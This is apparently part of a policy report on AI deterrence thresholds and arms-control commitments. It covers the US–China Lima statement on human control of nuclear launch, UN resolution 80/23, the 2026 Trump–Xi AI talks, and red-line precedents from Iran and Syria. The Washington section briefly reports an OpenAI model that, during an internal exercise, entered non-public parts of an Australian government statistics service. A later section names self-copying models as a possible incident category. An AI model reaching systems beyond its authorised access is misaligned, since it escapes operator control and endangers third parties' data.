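Some commentators rated the agreement highly. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it "a big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the American readout largely repeated the previous year's, and identified the sentence on human control as the one notable development. On this view, the Lima agreement was valuable because it got China to make any public commitment about AI and nuclear weapons, which later negotiators could build on. MPR News's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) also presented the agreement as a beginning.

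Fearon's account of signaling supports the view that the statement was nearly costless. Neither government spent anything on it, so it sank no costs. It also hardly tied their hands, because an audience can punish a leader for breaking a promise only if it can find out, and the workings of nuclear command are secret. Russia's delegate made a similar point about undefined pledges to a UN committee in October 2025, saying that without agreed definitions of AI and human control, any declaration on the subject would be "speculative in nature" and open to many interpretations, according to the automated record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Russia had its own reasons for not wanting such a declaration from the UN, but the criticism fits the Lima sentence well.

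If Lima was a first step, further steps should have followed by now, such as an agreed definition or talks on verification. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or limits on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

The pledge has lasted, and other nuclear states have made similar statements. The Trump administration, which had promised Biden's team nothing, reaffirmed in May 2026 that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper on arms control that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Russia stated in its report to the 2026 review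 conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the Lima statement. India and Russia may have been describing what they already did, as the United States, Britain and France had in 2022.

The promise has gained supporters, but its content has not expanded. That is still a better result than skeptics might have predicted, because a statement that meant nothing to either side could easily have disappeared when Biden left office. But it gives no reason to think a government would agree as readily to a threshold that required it to stop doing something.

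### The 2025 General Assembly resolution

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn these separate pledges into a demand on every nuclear-armed state. It began consultations in July and put forward a draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The General Assembly adopted it on December 1 as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly took note of the affirmation China and the United States made in Lima and urged "other similar explicit declarations". The Assembly thereby treated two separate readouts as a single commitment. It demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over their nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously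 initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico assured other delegations that it would create no new process and cost nothing. All nine nuclear-armed states nevertheless opposed it or abstained, including seven that had made or supported a similar pledge by mid-2026.

| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Public position on human control |
|---|---|---|
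| United States | Against | Pledged in 2022, again in 2024 and 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Against | Pledged in 2022 |
| France | Against | Pledged in 2022 |
| Russia | Against | Stated in 2026 |
| China | Abstained | Affirmed in 2024 |
| India | Abstained | Pledged in 2026 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action |
| Israel | Against | None on the Arms Control Association's list |
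| North Korea | Against | None on the Arms Control Association's list |

The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, as Mennesson and Harjani report. Russia called it premature and wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, but it abstained. Pakistan objected partly because the resolution covered only command systems and left out other risks from combining AI with nuclear weapons. It also thought the resolution overlooked how much nuclear states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose about them. Israel and North Korea do not appear among the states that explained their votes in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and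 Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

The objections went beyond wording. In a separate vote, 8 states opposed the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda and 44 abstained, although the paragraph only scheduled another discussion. Egypt, which voted in favor, regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in order to win over the nuclear states and that they had still "elected to turn their back", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

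The American vote is the most striking because in May 2024 Washington had publicly asked China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide on nuclear use, and eighteen months later it opposed a resolution urging all nuclear-armed states to publish such policies. The change of president partly explains this. The Trump administration was generally hostile to international AI governance, and *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects its votes with its aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. American diplomats also said, in the *Explanation of vote* (United States, 2025) on that year's nuclear resolutions, that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

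But Britain and France voted the same way without a comparable change of government policy on AI. A better explanation for all three votes is that the resolution would have limited these countries more than their own pledges did. They had promised human involvement in actions critical to a decision on nuclear use. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire command systems, and asked them to tell other states how they were putting this into practice. Nuclear powers have been willing to announce a limit that they wrote and can interpret themselves, but much less willing to accept one written by 118 other governments.

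## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments discussed AI in general, whereas the 2024 Lima statement had dealt with nuclear launch decisions. But they published very little about what either country may or may not do with AI. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

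### Beijing, May

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the American and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing AI "guardrails" and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. At the time, banks were hurrying to repair their systems after Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious software vulnerabilities, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use such a model to disrupt financial markets.

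Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted there would be talks if China were leading. He said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then roll them out to the world. Chinese diplomats would have struggled to sign a text on those terms.

The protocol was easy to agree on because it targeted criminals and terrorists and did not require either government to limit its own AI. Both governments carried forward a more general phrase from Beijing, a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026) traces the phrase to the May visit. In nuclear arms control, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Trump and Xi applied the phrase to the relationship as a whole.

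### Washington, September

Economic officials prepared the AI part of Xi's state visit. They met in New York beforehand and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called these exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) and described them as part of trade consultations. This helps explain why the Treasury secretary became a leading American spokesman on AI and China.

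Each government had recently treated warnings about AI as a trick to slow its country down. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in public protest, and the heads of several AI companies had called for stricter regulation. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of fearmongering to help the United States. A government that declared an AI deterrence threshold would face the same suspicion, since its rival could easily see the threshold as an attempt to win the race.

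On September 24, the day of the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI development was "always under human control".

The White House then published its account, the *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on Friday, September 25, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published China's account on Saturday. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages of both, which compare as follows.

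| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Second agreement | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

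The passages are so alike that diplomats almost certainly negotiated one text, which each side then edited. Most of the edits concerned the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use his term. But the Chinese text does not use it, and neither does *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin that China's state agency Xinhua issued the same day.

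The difference would matter more in a text that prohibited something. If the two leaders agreed that neither country would let "SI" command weapons, the ban would cover every AI system under the White House's usage, including those that armed forces already have, but might cover nothing that exists today under the older sense of superintelligence. A government that regretted the promise could adopt the narrower meaning without appearing to break its word.

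The incident channel is comparable to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after ordinary diplomatic messages had proved too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. Lawfare, which covers national security law, had published a proposal for a similar US–China "AI hotline" covering civilian and military systems. Leaders on a nuclear hotline would usually know what kind of event they were discussing, but neither Washington nor Beijing has defined an AI incident. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. The September texts do not specify whether Washington should have told Beijing about such a case.

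EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two months later that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

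### The session planned for November

It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. As of November 17, the two governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes. In Reuters' report of his television interview after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent did not mention a session.

The governments may have regarded the summit itself as the exchange. In a prepared speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". China's public summary listed neither subject. Bessent also spoke of "establishing a new dialogue", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China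 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which sounds like a forum still being set up. The September texts, by contrast, had promised the "next" exchange, so the talks before Xi's visit presumably counted as the first.

### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met on November 19 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterward, three speakers gave different accounts of what the two leaders had agreed on AI.

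**Trump's remark on guardrails.** Trump said that he and Xi had agreed some guardrails were needed, but he named none and gave no details. Reports differ on the adjective he used. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance adds that the two men discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into what it meant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also said at the APEC meeting that day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The two positions are compatible, since a president can want an understanding with one rival and still reject rules for everyone.

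According to China's written account, Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. He had said much the same in Washington in September, so Americans learned nothing new about his position. Urging is also weaker than recording a point both leaders had accepted. After Lima, by contrast, China's Foreign Ministry had listed human control of nuclear weapons among the meeting's "common understandings". The two sides did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan, but it was for the relationship in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

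**Bessent's statement on military AI.** On November 20, after returning from China, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This was by far the most specific of the three accounts, and he called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that neither government included the agreement in any written statement it released after the talks.

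Bessent described the agreement differently each time he mentioned it. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A warship's defensive gun that uses AI to fire at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly, would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second or third. The first version would therefore force both navies to change how they defend their ships, while the other two might not require any changes.

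### The outcomes under the four-part test

None of the outcomes is a declaration in the strict sense, because neither government said in any of them what it would do to a violator.

| Outcome | Speaker can commit the state | Names an AI activity | Observable | Includes a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing: protocol on non-state actors | Doubtful; Bessent described talks still under way | Yes, but only by criminals and terrorists | Partly, through attacks | No |
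| Washington: dialogue and incident channel | Yes, both governments | No; "incidents" has no definition | No | Notification only |
| Shenzhen: Trump's guardrails | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shenzhen: Xi's call for human control | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Shenzhen: Bessent's statement | Only with the president's backing | Yes, military decisions | Partly | No |

Xi's call is slightly better than Trump's remark because it describes a condition, that people should stay in control. But it covers everything from chatbots to missile defense, so a rival could not tell which project would go too far.

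Bessent's statement comes closest to a declaration in the broad sense. Its main weakness is that it came from a Treasury secretary, who has no authority over the armed forces and was reporting what two other people had agreed. If Trump or Xi put the same sentence in writing, it could reasonably be called a shared prohibition, and it would be broader than Lima's because it would also cover conventional war. Compliance would still be hard to check. Satellites can detect a missile strike but not whether an officer approved it, and "involved" could describe either an officer who authorizes each target or one who merely switched the system on that morning.

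Of the meetings' outcomes, only the incident channel is supposed to tie an action to an event. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, Beijing would presumably alert Washington, whereas deterrence would need a threat from Washington. The channel could still make a later threshold more workable, because honest incident reports would reduce the risk of misreading that undermined the threat in the earlier worked example. But a government hiding a dangerous project could also use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

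### What is lost when a commitment exists only in an interview

The first loss is exact wording. Bessent's prepared speech of November 10 was vague, but presumably on purpose. Ten days later, answering questions on television, he was much more specific and much less consistent. Nobody had to choose between "any" decision and "major" actions before he spoke, whereas officials who draft a written commitment have to make that choice, and if they leave it open they usually do so deliberately.

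Beijing also had no part in choosing the words Bessent used in the interview. There is no agreed Chinese version, so nobody knows how "autonomous" or "involved" would be translated. China could later dispute his account without withdrawing anything it had published. The dispute over the term "super intelligence" gives some reason for caution, because it too began with an American claim about what Xi had accepted, which the Chinese text did not support. The agreement may still be real, since Xi had called for human control of AI at both autumn meetings, and a rule for military decisions would fit that position well.

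Audience costs would also be low, because neither government's written account includes the promise. If an American system violated it, the White House could say the secretary had spoken loosely. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The practical losses may be greater. Military lawyers and weapons buyers follow directives, and they cannot write a remark on CNBC into a contract or a rule of engagement. Other governments cannot easily build on it either. The UN General Assembly could cite the Lima statement in its 2025 resolution because the American and Chinese governments had both published the sentence in nearly the same words. A diplomat who wanted to cite the Shenzhen agreement would have to rely on an American cabinet member's account of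 what China's president thinks.

The protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced in his May interview gives a rough indication of what happens to such commitments. The sentences on AI that the two governments agreed in September do not mention it. Xi did say in Washington that the two sides could together guard against "misuse or malicious use", so the idea survived, and officials may have kept working on the protocol privately. But the public cannot tell whether they finished, changed or dropped it.

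Unwritten commitments can hold, as when John F. Kennedy privately promised in 1962 to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, and did so within months. But he had to keep that promise only once, and Moscow could see whether the missiles had gone. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions has to last for decades, through changes of leadership, and mostly inside systems the other side never sees.

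### Groundwork for a shared prohibition, or no constraint at all

The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, CBS News reported, but analysts thought it important that the two governments had set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. The two sides had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could hold up even those.

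The most developed plan is Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by IAPS. They recommend a standing body modeled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides benefit. The body would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying the other side, and review incidents afterward.

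The shared definitions would contribute most to a prohibition. To decide which incidents to report, American and Chinese officials would have to agree in writing on what separates a dangerous incident from an ordinary one. Later negotiators could then attach a ban or a penalty to an agreed category, such as "a model that copies itself outside its developer's control." Without such definitions, the two governments would have to negotiate the category and the ban together, probably during a crisis.

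But the features that make a channel acceptable also keep it from constraining anyone. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes a channel that is "communication-only and voluntary", with no enforceable commitments and no advantage to either side. This is sensible advice for getting a channel started, but a government could follow it, report every incident faithfully, and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

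Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely anytime soon, though modest steps might lead to closer ties. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in the article that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump had told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Beijing likewise emphasized progress in AI, calling the talks an "important pathway" for advancing it, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

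The governments' actions around the summits support the skeptics. On the Monday before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. The dispute over chips and export controls was still unresolved when the meeting ended (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent himself said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

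The skeptics are right about AI development, since nothing from the three meetings would have required either country to train a smaller model, delay a release or leave AI research to humans. The case that the meetings laid groundwork is stronger for military use, where a rule about who may launch an attack need not slow research. Both governments have already accepted such a rule for nuclear weapons, and Bessent's account suggests that they may accept a broader one, which they could put in writing as early as the Miami summit.

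## Leaders' speeches and spoken threats

In 2012, two leaders publicly told other governments where they had to stop. Barack Obama did so on August 20, while answering a reporter's question about Syria's chemical weapons. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, did so on September 27, when he drew a red line across a picture of a bomb at the UN General Assembly. Netanyahu's speech is the closest precedent for an AI deterrence threshold, because he aimed it at a technical program that a rival was running on its own soil, claimed was peaceful, and advanced in small steps.

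### Netanyahu's line on uranium enrichment

Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. Iran was using centrifuges to enrich uranium to up to 5 percent and up to 20 percent, and said both were for reactor fuel.

In a speech his government titled *The Red Line*, Netanyahu divided the path to a bomb into low, medium and high enrichment. He said Iran had finished the first stage and was well into the second, enrichment to 20 percent. He put the line just before Iran completed that stage, which he expected it to do by the spring or summer of 2013.

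The marks at 70 and 90 percent on Netanyahu's drawing confused many people. Herzog (2012), in *Beyond the Red Line*, complained that viewers could not tell whether "90 percent" referred to the distance to a bomb or the purity of the uranium. Arms Control Wonk's *Bibi's Bomb* (2012) explains that the marks show how much of the enrichment work is complete. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 uranium atoms, of which 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves 7 in 140, or 5 percent. Removing another 105 leaves 7 in 35, or 20 percent. Removing only 27 more leaves 7 in 8, close to weapons grade. This simplified example shows why Iran's stock of 20 percent uranium worried Israel so much.

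Netanyahu never said how many kilograms of enriched uranium would cross the line. Others estimated the figure from the amount of weapons-grade uranium that international inspectors use as their reference for one bomb, an amount containing about 25 kg of uranium-235. Collina and Kimball (2012), in *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran*, thought about 200 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent would be enough to produce that amount, and an Israeli journalist put the figure at 260 kg. The usual estimate became 240 to 250 kg. Hymans and Gratias point out that Netanyahu treated having that much highly enriched uranium as practically the same as having a bomb, whereas Obama drew his line for Iran at a weapon.

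Netanyahu chose enrichment because Israel could see it. Enrichment takes thousands of centrifuges in large plants, while Iran could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom. He called the enrichment plants "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target". MIRI's proposal to place an AI threshold at chips and data centers relies on the same reasoning, that a government should pick an early stage it can observe over a later one it might miss. But a leader speaking about AI would have no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were already measuring Iran's uranium and reporting the totals every few months. Netanyahu stressed that he had used their public figures and no secret intelligence.

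He said where the line should go and predicted that Iran would back down, but he did not say that Israel would attack. Listeners took the speech as a threat of attack because Israel had been hinting at one for years, and Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, summarized the message as a promise that Israel would act. If the four-part test is applied to uranium instead of AI, the speech meets the first three conditions by itself but the fourth only when combined with those earlier hints.

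Netanyahu was also addressing Washington, because he wanted the United States to adopt his red line. Herzog, a retired Israeli general, thought this backfired because Obama had to refuse in public, which showed Iran how far apart the two allies were.

### What Iran's stockpile did next

Centrifuges can enrich uranium only as a gas, so the important figure was the amount of uranium enriched to 20 percent that was in gas form. The table uses Collina and Kimball's figures for August 2012, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) for the next two rows, The Iran Primer's *UN Report* (2013) for November 2013, and an IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014) for the last row.

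| Report | 20% uranium produced to date | Still in gas form |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012, before the speech | 189 kg | 91 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | 186 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg |
| November 2014 | 448 kg | None, apart from a 0.6 kg reference sample |

The stock of gas doubled in the year after the speech, then leveled off about 50 kg short of the line. Iran kept enriching, and made another 48.5 kg between May and August 2013, but it converted so much gas into solid form for reactor fuel that the stock grew by less than 4 kg.

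Israeli officials quickly credited the speech. *The Thin Red Line* (Makovsky and Tudin, 2013) quotes one as saying that Iran had "internalized our red line". Many Israelis felt that events had vindicated Netanyahu.

The timing counts against this. By August 2012, a month before the speech, Iran had already set aside about 98 kg of its 20 percent uranium for reactor fuel. In October 2012, The Forward's *Iran Steps Back From Bomb* reported three possible reasons for that decision, offered by Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister. Talk of an Israeli or American attack might have deterred Iran, or Iran might have wanted to avoid a crisis before the American election or to show the IAEA that it was keeping its commitments. Only the first is deterrence, and it would have come from general talk of war, since Netanyahu had not yet drawn his line.

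Others thought Iran was evading the line. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, said Iran could turn the solid material back into gas within a week, perhaps without anyone noticing. He estimated that it really had as much as 280 kg. Amos Yadlin, a former chief of Israeli military intelligence, announced in April 2013 that Iran had crossed the line. According to The Forward's *Israel’s Credibility on Line Over Iran Threats*, he reasoned that Iran had left 80 kg of the converted uranium as a powder it could easily turn back into gas, and that counting this powder took the total past 250 kg. Netanyahu's office would not comment on Yadlin's claim but noted that the prime minister had recently described Iran as still getting closer to the line, and Israel did not attack.

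Some experts doubted that such a precise line could decide anything. Gary Samore, who had advised Obama on nuclear proliferation, said that nobody, including the Iranians, knew exactly how much uranium enriched to 20 percent a bomb would take, because Iran had never tried to make one. He preferred to call the line a "red zone". Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official, said that no government would go to war over a few kilograms, and that Iran could delay reaching the line for as long as it liked. Both spoke to Reuters for The Forward's *Obama Won’t Trip Over Netanyahu’s Iran ‘Red Line’*.

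In November 2013 Iran agreed with six world powers to eliminate its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium by diluting or converting all of it, and a year later the IAEA confirmed that it had. Allison observed that Netanyahu should have welcomed this agreement by his own measure, but Netanyahu called it a "historic mistake". Israeli officials could answer that his warnings helped bring about the sanctions that led Iran to negotiate. That is probably partly true, but the speech was only a small part of years of pressure.

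The speech probably had a limited effect. It cannot have started the conversion, but it may have influenced how large Iran let the gas stock become. A government watching the limit would likely let its stock level off a little below it, although steady demand for reactor fuel could produce the same numbers.

Even on that reading, the line's precision had a disadvantage for Israel. Herzog had warned that a public line implies permission to go up to it, and that Iran would feel safe advancing everything the line didn't cover. In the three months to August 2013, Iran installed another 1,861 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, and produced 744 kg of low-enriched uranium. Makovsky and Tudin reported that newer centrifuges could take uranium from 5 percent enrichment to weapons grade in three to five weeks, so a limit on 20 percent material was becoming less useful anyway.

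An AI threshold based on the number of chips in one data center would have a similar loophole, since a rival could spread its chips over several buildings and link them when it was ready.

JTA's *Israel’s ever-shifting red lines, and what’s missing from the Iran debate* relays Allison's argument that Israel had damaged its credibility by retreating to the next red line each time Iran crossed one.

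Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, nearly thirteen years after the speech, when the program was at a much later stage than the one Netanyahu had marked on the drawing. By then Iran had produced more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The Irish Times (2025) reported that Netanyahu justified the attack by claiming that Iran had gone far beyond his line and had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into a weapon.

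### Obama's unplanned threshold on Syria

Obama arrived in the White House briefing room unannounced. He began with Medicare and spent about twenty minutes on subjects that included his opponent's tax returns and the war in Afghanistan. The last reporter he called on, Chuck Todd, asked whether he might use the military to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. Todd also asked about the tax returns, and Obama answered that question first.

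President Obama said his "red line" on Syria was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his "calculus" (White House, 2012). When the reporter Chuck Todd followed up, Obama warned of "enormous consequences".

Obama defined the threshold poorly. "A whole bunch" sets no quantity, and "moving around" would cover Syrian soldiers taking shells to a safer depot. Within a minute or so, he spoke both of a changed calculus, which commits a president only to think again, and of enormous consequences, which sound like war.

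Before Obama made his "red line" comment, his team had been meeting to work out how to warn Syria's leader, Bashar al-Assad. One official said they wanted to "put a chill into the Assad regime" without trapping Obama into any particular action, according to Slate's *Does Obama Wish He Could Take Back Syria “Red Line” Comment?* (2013). ABC News' *Obama's Off-the-Cuff 'Red Line' Creates Syria Dilemma* (2013) reports that several aides said he had gone much further than they had planned.

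National Review disputes the idea that Obama's red line was entirely a slip. In December 2012, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and the White House press secretary repeated it in what looked like coordinated statements, although the administration had had more than three months to drop it. Obama seems to have improvised the wording, and his government then adopted it, perhaps because a public correction would have shown Assad that the threat was empty.

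On August 21, 2013, a year and a day after the press conference, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, outside Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) puts the death toll at roughly 1,400. Nine days after the attack, Obama said that American intelligence had "high confidence" that the Syrian government was responsible (*Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 2013). The threat had not deterred Assad, and its vagueness did not help Obama, because nobody could argue that an attack on this scale fell short of "a whole bunch".

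Obama tried to share responsibility for the commitment. On September 4 he said, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line," referring to the international ban on chemical weapons (Greenberg 2013, *In Context*). Critics mocked him for it, which is at least consistent with the theory of audience costs.

Another unscripted remark rescued Obama. When John Kerry, Clinton's successor as secretary of state, was asked whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack, he said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons. Russia turned this into a formal proposal. According to USA Today, Obama had planned his televised address of September 10 as a call to arms, but he ended up both arguing for missile strikes and expressing willingness to explore the Russian plan. Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons.

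The results were mixed. Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, and all the banned chemicals on its list left the country in 2014 for destruction, according to Al-Bab (2025). But after Assad's fall, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported in May. In September, L'Orient Today (2026) reported that Syria had begun destroying leftover materials.

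Obama's threshold therefore failed to prevent the attack, but the threat of strikes helped remove the declared arsenal afterward. Many of his critics give the threat too little credit, since missiles alone would probably have left much of the arsenal in place. A government could not count on a similar recovery after a rival crossed an AI threshold. Inspectors could watch Syria load its chemicals onto ships, but a laboratory that surrendered a dangerous model could keep a copy on a few drives. Those drives would be far easier to hide than the rockets that stayed hidden in Syria for more than a decade.

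### Iran's threat against Stargate UAE

On April 3, 2026, in the second month of the US–Israeli war on Iran, Iran threatened to destroy an AI data center. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, made the threat in a video that circulated on social media. He was speaking for the headquarters that coordinates Iran's military operations.

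He said that if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants, Iran would retaliate against power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology in Israel, and against similar companies in the region with American shareholders. They would face "complete and utter annihilation". Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) reports that the video then zoomed in on a patch of apparently empty desert near Abu Dhabi on Google Maps, before switching to a night-vision view of the same place, which showed the $30 billion Stargate campus where OpenAI planned to run its models. A caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

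Iran had already shown that it could reach such targets. On March 1 its drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). The journal also cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 29 technology facilities on Iran's target list. Commercial data centers are large and fragile, and have no air defenses of their own. Still, Tom's Hardware asked why Iran, if it could strike Stargate, had not done so during the previous month. Iran had made similar threats against Nvidia, Microsoft and other American technology companies in the preceding weeks, and each threat it did not carry out gave its enemies a reason to discount the next.

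The video was a clearer deterrent threat than anything American or Chinese leaders have said about AI. It named a trigger that the whole world would see and described the response in brutal terms. But it did not set an AI threshold, because the trigger was an attack on power plants. OpenAI could have trained a model a hundred times more powerful at Stargate without crossing Iran's line, while the United States could have crossed it by bombing a single power station, even if Stargate had never operated.

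Iran chose the data center as a target because it was expensive, American-owned and exposed. A real threshold would have made the AI project the trigger for a strike rather than only the target. For example, Iran could have warned that it would strike if the campus began running targeting software for the US military.

The episode still has some bearing on MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* places open attacks on data centers high on its escalation ladder, but Iran went straight to them in the first days of a war, for reasons unrelated to the AI that might be developed there. A government that later threatens a rival's data centers over AI research will not have to convince anyone that states attack such buildings, though it will still have to justify doing so in peacetime.

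A ceasefire was in place by April 9. The public record does not show whether the threat influenced American decisions about the power plants.

### Trump's remarks in September 2026

Trump had two good opportunities to name an AI threshold in the weeks around Xi's state visit, one when he spoke to reporters in Ireland and the other when he addressed the General Assembly.

On September 13, a reporter asked Trump at his golf resort in Doonbeg whether AI companies should slow down or face regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down the day before, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but described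 none, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. Later that day he denied playing down the risks and said that AI would do far more good than harm.

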